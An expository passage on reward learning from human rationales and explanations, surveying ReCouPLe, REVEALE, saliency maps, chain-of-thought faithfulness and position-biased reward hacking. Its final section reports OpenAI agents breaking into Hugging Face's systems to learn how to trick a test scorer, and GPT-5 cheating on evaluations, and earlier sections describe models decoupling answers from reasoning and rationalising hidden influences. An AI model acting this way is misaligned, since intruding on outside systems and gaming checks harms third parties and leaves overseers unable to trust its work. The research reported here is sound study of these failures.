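In Meta-World, a program generated the rationales from the true reward, which is a sum of components such as gripping the puck or reaching the goal. It calculated how much each component contributed to the difference between two trajectories, then picked one at random using a softmax, which favours larger contributions. If two components contributed 2 and 1, it would pick the first 73% of the time. It then attached that component's set phrase, from a list of 15 covering all the tasks. The random choice imitates people who sometimes mention a secondary reason, but the program always had access to the true reward.

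The results therefore support the claim that ReCouPLe can use rationales to make a reward model less dependent on misleading features if the rationales are mostly correct. They don't show whether people's rationales meet that condition. Hwang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and they acknowledge that real rationales may be noisy or costly to collect. Of the four methods, only Basu and colleagues' was tested with people giving reasons for their own preferences, and that test had ten participants.

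### When the stated reason is incomplete or wrong

People rarely list everything that matters to them. Suppose the second number in the box example measures sturdiness instead of colour, and the evaluator cares about size and sturdiness equally. She prefers the large sturdy box (3, 2) to the small flimsy one (1, −2) and says "because it is larger", which is true but incomplete. The method of Peng and colleagues would then add a label preferring a large flimsy box to a small sturdy one. But she would value the large flimsy box at 1 and the small sturdy one at 3, so the added label reverses her preference. The equality loss of ReCouPLe would also push the reward for sturdiness towards zero.

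The numbers and her sentence are the same as in the original example, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a feature she left out because it was irrelevant from one she didn't think to mention. ReCouPLe-IC's looser constraint does not help here, because it also requires size to outweigh sturdiness. Leaving out a feature that is the same in both options is safer, since swapping it changes nothing and it adds nothing to the equality loss. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to mention that neither robot hit anyone.

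A stated reason can also be false. The evaluator may have chosen the red box because of its colour and afterwards given its size as the reason, without realising that the colour had influenced her. This could be an advantage if she sincerely thinks that size should decide, because the reward model would learn the standard she endorses. It would be a problem if she only said what sounded sensible.

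Random mistakes are less serious than consistent ones. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, feature answers that were no better than random reduced the method's performance to about that of plain comparisons. They also found that the algorithm learned more when simulated users could say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Consistent mistakes, however, accumulate in favor of the wrong reward. Suppose two clips differ by 2 in speed and by 2 in lane position. The person cares only about lane position but always names speed. If β is 1, three such answers raise the probability of the wrong reward from 0.5 to 0.998.

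If an evaluator says she chose a box for its size, a designer can check this rationale by showing her a large blue box and a small red one. If she chooses the small red box, size was not her main reason. But this comparison would have corrected the reward model even without a rationale. Rationales are therefore most useful, and also hardest to check, when the designer cannot set up such comparisons, for example because all the clips are old recordings.

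The evaluator's reason must also refer to something the reward model can represent. In Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching task, the model had all the positions and forces needed to recognise a scratch, but failed to learn the concept even from the largest dataset. Performance improved drastically when they added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched. An evaluator who writes "because it scratched the itch" gives the right reason, but the encoder would still have to learn what scratching is.

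### The agent can still act for another reason

Even a complete and honest rationale explains only why the evaluator preferred a trajectory, not why the agent acted as it did. An agent trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, as in CoinRun. For example, if the larger box is always red during training, an agent rewarded for choosing the larger box may learn to go for red boxes. Tien and colleagues make this distinction, citing work on goal misgeneralization.

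The ManiSkill results do not rule this out. Hwang and colleagues used the learned rewards to train policies in the colour-swapped scenes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always blue in these scenes, so a policy that reached for the blue cube would have done as well as one that reached for the larger cube. The trained policy's success is evidence that the reward model gave higher rewards for the right cube, but not that the policy chose by size. Testing the policy with both colour arrangements would show whether it chose by size.

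None of these methods collects the evaluator's opinion of what the agent was trying to do. A rationale such as "because it was looking for the larger box" would be a judgement about the agent, and it could be wrong even if the evaluator had described her own preference perfectly.

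## Approving or rejecting the agent's own explanation

An evaluator who gives rationales has to think of the features that matter. She may find it easier to check a program's explanation of what a learned reward depends on. If the explanation gives too much weight to the colour of a box, she can reject it without having thought of colour beforehand.

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) turned this idea into an algorithm called REVEALE, which can expose a wrong reward without needing new situations. Even on ordinary CoinRun levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end wall would have different explanations.

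### How REVEALE works

REVEALE starts with pairs of trajectories, each pair labelled to show which trajectory is better. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible reward function given these labels (the posterior). It then tests the most probable reward function on several states from the same trajectories.

For each test state, the evaluator sees the reward and a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature of the state influences that reward. If she approves the attribution, the algorithm records it as exactly right. If she rejects it, she can write the correct one herself, but few people could do this outside simple tasks. If she doesn't write one, the algorithm draws another reward function from the posterior and shows her its attribution for the same state, and she chooses whichever of the two is closer to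 the correct reasoning.

Her answers become constraints on the reward function. Let X_R(s) be the attribution that reward R produces in state s, and let d measure how different two attributions are. If she approved or wrote the attribution X, the reward must satisfy d(X, X_R(s)) = 0. If she ranked X₁ above X₂, it must satisfy

d(X₁, X_R(s)) < d(X₂, X_R(s))

The new posterior is

P(R | labels, answers) ∝ P(answers | R) × P(labels | R) × P(R)

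When rewards are weighted sums of features, P(answers | R) is zero for any reward function that violates a constraint and the same positive number for all others. The algorithm then tests the most probable remaining reward function and repeats the cycle until one passes every test.

Mahmud and colleagues tried three kinds of attribution. The gradient measures how fast the reward changes when a feature changes slightly. The saliency map is the gradient without its plus and minus signs. The third, LIME, fits a weighted sum of the features to the rewards of many states similar to the one being explained, and uses the weights as the attribution.

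### A pedestrian with two dogs

In their main example, a self-driving car learns from data in which the driver always stops when a person crosses the road with dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. Four reward functions fit these data equally well, and the intended one rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs. A later paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024), gives illustrative attributions for the function that rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs. The table adds invented numbers for the other three.

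| Reward for stopping for | Stops for a dog alone? | Pedestrian | Dogs | Pedestrian with dogs | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | No | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrians with dogs | No | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pedestrians or dogs | Yes | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All objects | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Suppose each reward starts with a probability of 0.25, and the algorithm happens to test "pedestrians with dogs". The evaluator notices that dogs alone count for only 0.15. She rejects the explanation because the car might not stop for a dog without an owner. The algorithm then shows her the attribution for "pedestrians or dogs", and she ranks it higher.

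The algorithm can check which rewards fit the ranking by comparing attributions with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions. The attribution for "all objects" has a similarity of 0.28 to the one the evaluator preferred and 0.38 to the one she rejected, so the ranking rules out that reward, along with "pedestrians with dogs". "Pedestrians" has similarities of 0.75 and 0.55, so it stays, now with a probability of 0.5, although it also ignores lone dogs. If the algorithm tests it next, the evaluator can reject it for giving dogs only 0.05, and a second ranking then leaves only the intended reward.

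She has corrected the car's behaviour towards a lone dog without having to foresee that situation, and without anyone having to stage it. She did have to know that dogs matter in their own right.

### How many explanations are enough

Mahmud and colleagues prove their main results for rewards that are weighted sums of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. The gradient of such a reward is w in every state, so one correct gradient explanation reveals the whole reward function. This is of limited use, because an evaluator who could write that explanation could have written the reward function by hand.

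Rankings are more realistic. With cosine similarity, ranking X₁ above X₂ tells the algorithm that

w · (X₁/|X₁| − X₂/|X₂|) > 0

This inequality cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and discards one side. If the attributions are random, the first ranking discards half the space. Mahmud and colleagues count every later ranking as another halving, so the number of rankings needed to remove x per cent of the possible reward functions is

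k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

To remove 90 per cent takes log₂ 10 = 3.3, so four rankings are enough, and 99 per cent takes seven.

These numbers are optimistic. Mahmud and colleagues note that real attributions may not be random. Later rankings also tend to remove less than half of what is left, because the intended reward is more likely to lie in the larger part. With two features, one ranking leaves half of the possible directions for w, but on average two leave a third instead of a quarter, and seven leave an eighth instead of 1/128. The formula is more accurate when there are many features. Even then, removing 99 per cent of the volume may not narrow down w much, because a shape in ten dimensions loses that much if its width in each dimension shrinks to 63 per cent.

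Saliency maps reveal less because they don't show whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. Even a perfect map leaves up to 2ᵈ possible reward functions for d features, or 32 for five. It can show that dogs matter a great deal without showing whether the car should avoid them or drive at them.

### Five tests with a simulated evaluator

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated worlds. In each, the training data were misleading in some way:

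- In WaterWorld, the agent should avoid water, which is always in the same places during training and elsewhere in the test.
- DogWalk is the example with the car.
- In LavaLand, the agent should avoid lava, which never appears in training.
- In AVNav, a car should choose safe and comfortable routes, but roads with a good mobile signal also tend to have a history of accidents.
- CoinRush resembles CoinRun. The agent collects coins and avoids enemies, and both have fixed colours in training but not in the test.

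The first three rewards are weighted sums, but the other two are not, so the algorithm represented each of those with a neural network. The algorithm received 128 trajectories and 64 ranked pairs of explanations for each weighted sum, and 1,024 trajectories and 256 pairs for each network. The table gives the average reward of the resulting policies in the test worlds, over 60 repetitions.

| World | No explanations | Ranked gradients | Ranked LIME | Ranked saliency maps | True reward known |
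|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Ranked gradients came close to the best possible result everywhere except in AVNav. More trajectories alone would not have achieved this, because without explanations accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for the weighted sums and 1,024 for the networks. In DogWalk, saliency maps did much worse than no explanations at all, as expected, because they don't show whether dogs are good or bad. In AVNav, explanations mainly prevented very poor policies. The worst policy scored −24.0 without explanations and −4.7 with ranked gradients.

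LIME is less dependable than it appears from the table. In *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the study, ranked LIME explanations scored 32.0 in CoinRush, slightly below the 33.3 without explanations.

Neither version describes any human participants. The main study involved 3,840 rankings for one method in one world (60 repetitions with 64 pairs), so the evaluator was evidently a program that knew the true reward. It could calculate the attribution that the true reward would produce and pick the candidate closer to it. The results therefore show how well REVEALE works when the evaluator understands every explanation and never makes a mistake.

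### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

In 2021, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* found no comprehensive comparison of ways to explain reward functions to people, and no comprehensive way to assess whether people had understood them. Many studies of agent explanations just ask participants how well they understood. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that this measures opinions, and recommend tasks with a correct answer, such as picking an agent's goal from a list.

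Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used this task with 100 people recruited online. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal. One agent received a reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for each moment it stayed alive. The fourth received a penalty for each moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had, and said how confident they were.

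Each person saw four kinds of explanation, with four questions about each. The explanations were a video of the agent in a similar situation during training; a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps; a sentence describing its next action; and a saliency map, a picture that highlights what most influenced that action. Guessing would get 25 per cent of the answers right.

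| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers for each kind of explanation, the margin of error is about four points, so the last two results are compatible with guessing. The forecast did better mainly because of one goal, losing a life. Only the agent with that goal expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign. They got it right 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 30 per cent on the other three goals.

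Saliency maps seem to have misled people in a consistent way. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, people most often said it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the parts of the picture that matter to people differ from those that matter to the network.

The study had no condition without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. The most successful explanation was a video of the agent playing, which gave people more behaviour to infer a goal from, as they did with the dots in the mazes. Answers were also marked correct if they matched the goal the agent was trained on. Since the agents sometimes played badly, and trained agents can acquire other goals, a few answers marked wrong might have described an agent better than the one marked correct.

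### Confidence and sensible goals

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38 per cent of these were correct, hardly better than the 35 per cent for all answers. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy only with the videos. With descriptions of the next action, 20.8 per cent of the 48 very confident answers were correct.

Asking people whether they had understood was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the descriptions of the next action almost as highly as the videos, though they were 24 points less accurate with the descriptions. They rated the forecasts lowest, but their accuracy with them was second highest. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, also found that people performed poorly on such tasks despite high confidence.

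When the explanation described only the next action, people chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers and "eat dots" in 111, although each goal was correct in 100. Towers and colleagues tentatively suggest that people would rather believe that an agent wants to survive or eat dots than that it wants to lose a life, but they say this needs further research. The results only partly fit this explanation, because people chose "lose a life" 86 times but eating energy pills and ghosts, which is a sensible goal, only 59 times.

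Such a bias would matter for anyone who has to approve explanations, because an evaluator who expects sensible goals would find it hardest to recognise the strange ones she most needs to reject.

### What this means for REVEALE

People might rank REVEALE's explanations correctly more often than the quarter or half of the time seen in the Ms. Pacman study. Participants in that study had to work out which of four goals an agent had from a single explanation. REVEALE's evaluator knows what she wants and has to say which of two explanations is closer to it, so she would be right half the time by guessing. She also judges a list of named features such as "dogs", which is easier to read than a heat map. The explanations she sees describe a reward function, whereas the Ms. Pacman explanations described an agent's decisions.

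REVEALE, however, needs much greater accuracy. In the version for weighted sums, one wrong ranking permanently reduces the intended reward's probability to zero. If an evaluator gets each ranking right 90 per cent of the time, independently, the intended reward survives seven rankings with a probability of 0.48 and 64 rankings with a probability of 0.001. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, it survives 64 rankings only about half the time. Mistakes do less harm if they occur only when two explanations are nearly the same, since a reward very close to the intended one may then survive.

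A wrong approval is more serious. The algorithm treats an approved attribution as exactly right, and the gradient of a weighted sum contains all the weights, so one careless approval could make the algorithm settle on the wrong reward immediately. The confidence of the Ms. Pacman participants suggests that evaluators would not notice such mistakes themselves.

The version for neural networks is more forgiving. It gives a ranking the probability

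exp(−αd₁) / (exp(−αd₁) + exp(−αd₂))

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the reward's own explanation to the preferred and the rejected one, and α controls how much the distances matter. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a surprising answer then makes a reward less likely instead of impossible. Mahmud and colleagues list guarantees for evaluators of different accuracy as future work.

### Explanations that direct attention

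People may do better if an explanation only points out where to look and leaves the judgement to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns from demonstrations and then names the feature it is unsure about. For example, someone shows the robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so it sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy with the cup to show it.

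In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) measures feature i over the demonstration, θᵢ is the feature's importance to the person, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. If she paid no attention to the laptop, its β is 0 and its importance does not affect what she does, so the demonstrations contain no information about that importance. The algorithm looks for features that vary more than they would if she had attended to them. For example, the robot then tells her that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

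Merker and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with 12 people. They told everyone what mattered: keeping the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: the robot asked for them without comment, first performed the task as it had learned it, or named the neglected feature.

After the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of true rewards among the test trajectories. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when people received no comment, and by 0.016 when they watched the robot. People who saw the robot's behaviour did no better than people who saw nothing, and apparently did not work out which feature was missing. The gains are small, and they depended partly on a calculation that gave the new demonstrations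 more weight on the named feature. The explanation was always correct by design, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a wrong one.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets people ask the questions, by describing a behaviour and getting back video clips of the agent that match. A user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. In a game where a frog crosses a road, the agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason, and a user could ask for clips where this happened even though the road ahead was free. In a study, participants who knew something about AI were better at finding faulty behaviour with this system than with a fixed selection of clips. They also formed and tested their own hypotheses about the agent.

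This method searches for distinguishing situations and suits the kind of evidence that worked best in Ms. Pacman. However, it can only find clips already in its library, so a search for a dog alone will fail if no clip shows one.

People often explain an action by what it makes possible later. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations. Most of these referred to a future action that the present one made possible, such as training soldiers now in order to attack later. The researchers then built explanations of this form, and a study with 90 people found that they helped people predict what agents would do better than two older kinds of explanation did. But someone can predict an agent's next action correctly without knowing its goal. For example, anyone who has watched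 the CoinRun agent for a while can predict that it will go right.

### When an explanation misdescribes the agent

The explanations discussed so far have been accurate but hard to interpret. An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning it does not match what the agent's choices or the learned reward depend on.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims about agents based on these maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

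Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this type by changing the game itself. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known claim is that trained agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map seems to support this, since it lights up at the tunnel. But when they moved the bricks sideways, the bright area became weaker on one side of the screen and stronger on the other, rather than simply moving with the tunnel, so the location mattered at least as much as the tunnel.

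In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted enemies. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's brightness had no meaningful relation to its distance from the player, and moving enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to how bright they were. The researchers who looked at the maps had thought enemies near the player were brightest, which was the pattern they expected.

The map also highlighted the score on the screen. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse, by widely varying amounts, so its choices did depend on the displayed score, as the map indicated. But the maps looked much the same in every version, and changes in them had almost no relation to changes in the agent's success. A map can therefore correctly identify an influence on the agent without showing how the agent uses it. Atrey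 and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which experiments must then test. Such an experiment resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test.

Gradients of a reward function can mislead in a similar way. For a weighted sum they are exact, but for a neural network they describe only small changes around one state. Take a pedestrian p and a dog d, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and two possible penalties for not stopping:

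pedestrian or dog: −min(1, p + d)

pedestrian with dog: −max(0, p + d − 1)

Both penalties are −1 when a pedestrian walks a dog. The first is already at its limit there, so a slight change in p or d has no effect and the gradient is 0 for both features. The second has a gradient of −1 for each. An evaluator who wants the car to stop for any dog would look for an explanation in which dogs matter, and so would choose the second penalty, even though it makes the car ignore a dog on its own. As with Alice's several reasons for giving to charity, either the pedestrian or the dog would be enough, so neither seems to matter by itself.

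LIME does not necessarily solve this. If it fits a weighted sum to all four combinations of p and d and counts them equally, each feature gets a weight of −0.5 under both penalties. The DogWalk experiment avoids the problem because its reward has a separate feature for a person with a dog.

A simulated evaluator would also avoid it, for a different reason. It compares each explanation with the one that the true reward produces, so it would correctly prefer the gradient of zero, even though that looks odd. A person who knows she wants the car to stop for dogs doesn't have that explanation to compare with, so she would have to work out for herself that the right one gives dogs no weight in this state.

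## Judging the reasons of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. The evaluator can compare this stated reason with the agent's behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent could not state a reason. Unlike a feature attribution, a chain of thought is in ordinary words and is written by the same network that chooses the action.

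Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest train. It writes that the 9:15 costs least, and books the 9:15. An evaluator can ask three separate questions about this:

- Is the stated reason good? It is if the 9:15 really is the cheapest train and price is what should decide.
- Did the written comparison produce the booking? The network may have settled on the 9:15 because it was at the top of the list.
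- Would the agent have booked another train if the 9:15 had cost more?

She can judge whether the reason is good just by reading it and checking the prices. A researcher can test whether the text produced the booking by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, and seeing whether the booking changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used both methods and found that the answers of larger models often depended less on what they had written. Testing whether the booking depends on the price requires changing the price, as in Ward and colleagues' intervention test. The written comparison may have produced the booking even though the agent would have taken the 9:15 at any price, for instance because it falls back on the earliest train. Only the dependence on price makes price the agent's reason for acting, in the sense used so far.

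### From final answers to single steps

If training rewards only the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared this outcome feedback with process feedback, which relied on people's judgements of each step, on school-level problems. The two led to similar rates of wrong answers, but getting correct steps required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. The paper's best method left a reasoning error in 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

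Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used harder, competition-style problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as good, bad or neutral, and a reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. The researchers used the scores to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, and did not train the solver on them. The chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% when the choice was made by a reward model trained only on final answers.

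Correct answers with faulty reasoning were still common in 2025. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used AI judges to check the steps as well as the answers. Even leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, produced fully sound solutions to fewer than 10% of the problems. Accuracy was up to 65.5 percentage points lower when the steps also had to be sound than when only the answer was checked.

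Step-by-step feedback is about whether the written reasoning is good. A reader can check a written step of a calculation without knowing what happened inside the network. It is a further assumption that the model then acted on its calculation, and training can make that assumption false.

### When the right answer always comes first

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model version of CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. In the biased training set, the correct answer was always option A. In the control set, they shuffled the same options. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format of the reply, but not on the quality of the reasoning or whether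 it agreed with the choice.

Every label in the biased set was correct, and a model could earn the full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. The test had 135 new questions with shuffled options. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, answered about 67% of them correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After biased training, it chose A 99% of the time and answered about 26% correctly, which is close to guessing. The effect varied considerably among the ten models, and the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

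Many of the models that chose A had still worked out the right answer. In one example, the model had to find how much more one juice box costs than another. It correctly calculated $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, but then chose A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning–answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A numeric check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the reasoning was right but the choice was wrong.

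| Model | Numeric check, shuffled training | Numeric check, biased training | AI judge, shuffled training | AI judge, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma3 1B | 5.7 | 9.9 | 31.1 | 26.9 |

The two measures differ widely. For Qwen2.5 3B, the judge reported decoupling more than three times as often as the numeric check. The numeric check misses sound reasoning that ends with a different number. The judge probably reports decoupling too often, since it also reported it on 31.1% of questions for a Gemma model trained on shuffled options. Both measures rose sharply after biased training for the two smaller Qwen models and the Llama model, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

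The order of training may have helped to separate the models' choices from their reasoning. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before the reasoning, so they could have learned to choose A before they had produced any reasoning to base the choice on.

During biased training, a reader would have had no reason for suspicion, because a typical reply from a capable model could contain a correct calculation followed by the correct option. Rewarding the steps as well would not have distinguished a model that used its calculation to choose an answer from one that chose A regardless of the result, since both can calculate correctly. As with the displaced coin, the two strategies lead to different choices only when the correct answer is no longer A.

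Swapping the order of options also prevented a false conclusion about one model's preferences. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 1.5B to recommend a career, with "earning money by killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. After biased training, the model recommended killing in 84% of 50 replies. When the researchers swapped the options, it never recommended killing. An evaluator who saw only the original order might have concluded that the training had given the model murderous preferences. After 200 further training steps on shuffled problems, the model still chose killing in 70% of replies when that option came first. These results come from a single question and one deliberately strong correlation, so weaker correlations may have less effect.

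A stated reason can also be an excuse for a choice that something else determined. Mishra and colleagues cite two studies of this. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the answer was always A, and the models then argued for A in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern. Young (2026) gave open models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint but its final answer did not. In 0.5%, the final answer acknowledged the hint but the reasoning did not. So an evaluator who can read the reasoning will sometimes learn about an influence that the final answer omits, but reasoning that mentions no influence is weak evidence that there was none.

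### Inferring preferences from choices

Another approach ignores the agent's stated reasons and infers reasons from its choices, as inverse planning does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applied this approach to three models playing games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Both players received ten tokens in each round. In one game they could contribute tokens to a common good, in another they had to contribute enough to avoid a likely loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Each game also had environmental consequences, which the researchers reported to the players but did not count as money.

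The method assumes that a model values the result of a game by the formula

U = (1/10) × {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE}

Here X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is the environmental result. θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ are the weights the model gives to money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of the money weight that applies to the partner's money.

A contribution does not directly reveal these weights. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. In the last round, a contributed token costs the model 0.4 and brings the partner 0.8, so a model that cares only about money should contribute if θₐ is above 1/3. In an earlier round, if the partner always copies the model's previous move, even a completely selfish model should contribute, because the token costs it 0.4 now and brings it 0.8 in the next round.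 If the model keeps its tokens in that round, it may be selfish and short-sighted, or it may have made a mistake.

Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the model's decision errors along with its preferences. The probability of an action is

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full(a) + ωP_one(a)] + ε/11

P_full is the softmax probability of a contribution if the model plans to the end of the game, and P_one is the probability if it considers only the current round. The parameter ω is the share of short-sighted decisions, and ε is the share of random ones, which are spread evenly over the 11 possible contributions. For example, if a contribution has a probability of 0.9 with full planning and 0.02 when the model considers only the current round, its overall probability is 0.62 when ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.11. Three more parameters describe how reliably the model picks the better action, how much it discounts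 the future and how strongly it favours repeating its last move.

The researchers collected choices in 500 scenarios per game, repeating 100 of them ten times to measure the models' consistency. They also gave the models 15 kinds of one-off choice, most of them established tests from economics and psychology. In these tests, all three models weighted the partner's money about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, the models put almost all the monetary weight on their own earnings and gave the environment much less weight. Short-sightedness alone cannot explain the gap, because the models still earned more for themselves than the tests predicted in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

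In another experiment, the models received instructions to care about particular things. The preferences inferred from their choices broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games, but the exact weights depended on the game. Models told to care only about the environment, which corresponds to a weight of 1, had an average inferred weight of 0.985 in the game about avoiding a loss but only 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. The lower weight could mean that the models ignored their instructions, or that the game did not separate the motives well, since taking less from a shared resource can protect both the environment and one's own earnings.

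Preferences and error rates estimated in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as well as the assumption that the model pursued its instructions perfectly. This is evidence that the estimates describe something stable. However, Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision errors, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann described. The method gets a definite answer partly because it starts from the assumption that models tend to plan ahead and choose well. The models also had exact information about how their partner would behave. Without it, a mistaken belief about the partner could look like selfishness.

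### A judgement of motive in a real incident

In real incidents, investigators usually have to work with the behaviour and reasoning that an agent has already produced. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used such evidence to assess OpenAI's GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

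A harder case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation at the time, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark their work.

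The agents hoped to find records of other runs of the test. Such records could contain both solutions and clues about the marking, so the target alone was not enough to establish why the agents wanted them. In each task, the agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the flag for any task. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there. This resembles the intervention test, except that the agents themselves had made the outcome certain.

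The agents went on because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They had taken this idea from the paper describing the test, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Someone who assumed the agents knew how the scoring worked would have struggled to explain their behaviour. Their reasoning revealed the false belief, and therefore the purpose of their actions.

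An agent that expected this check would still have benefited from a genuine solution. However, many agents were already very confident that their task had no solution. This was often true, since the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. METR therefore considered the search for genuine solutions a weaker motive than the wish to trick the scorer.

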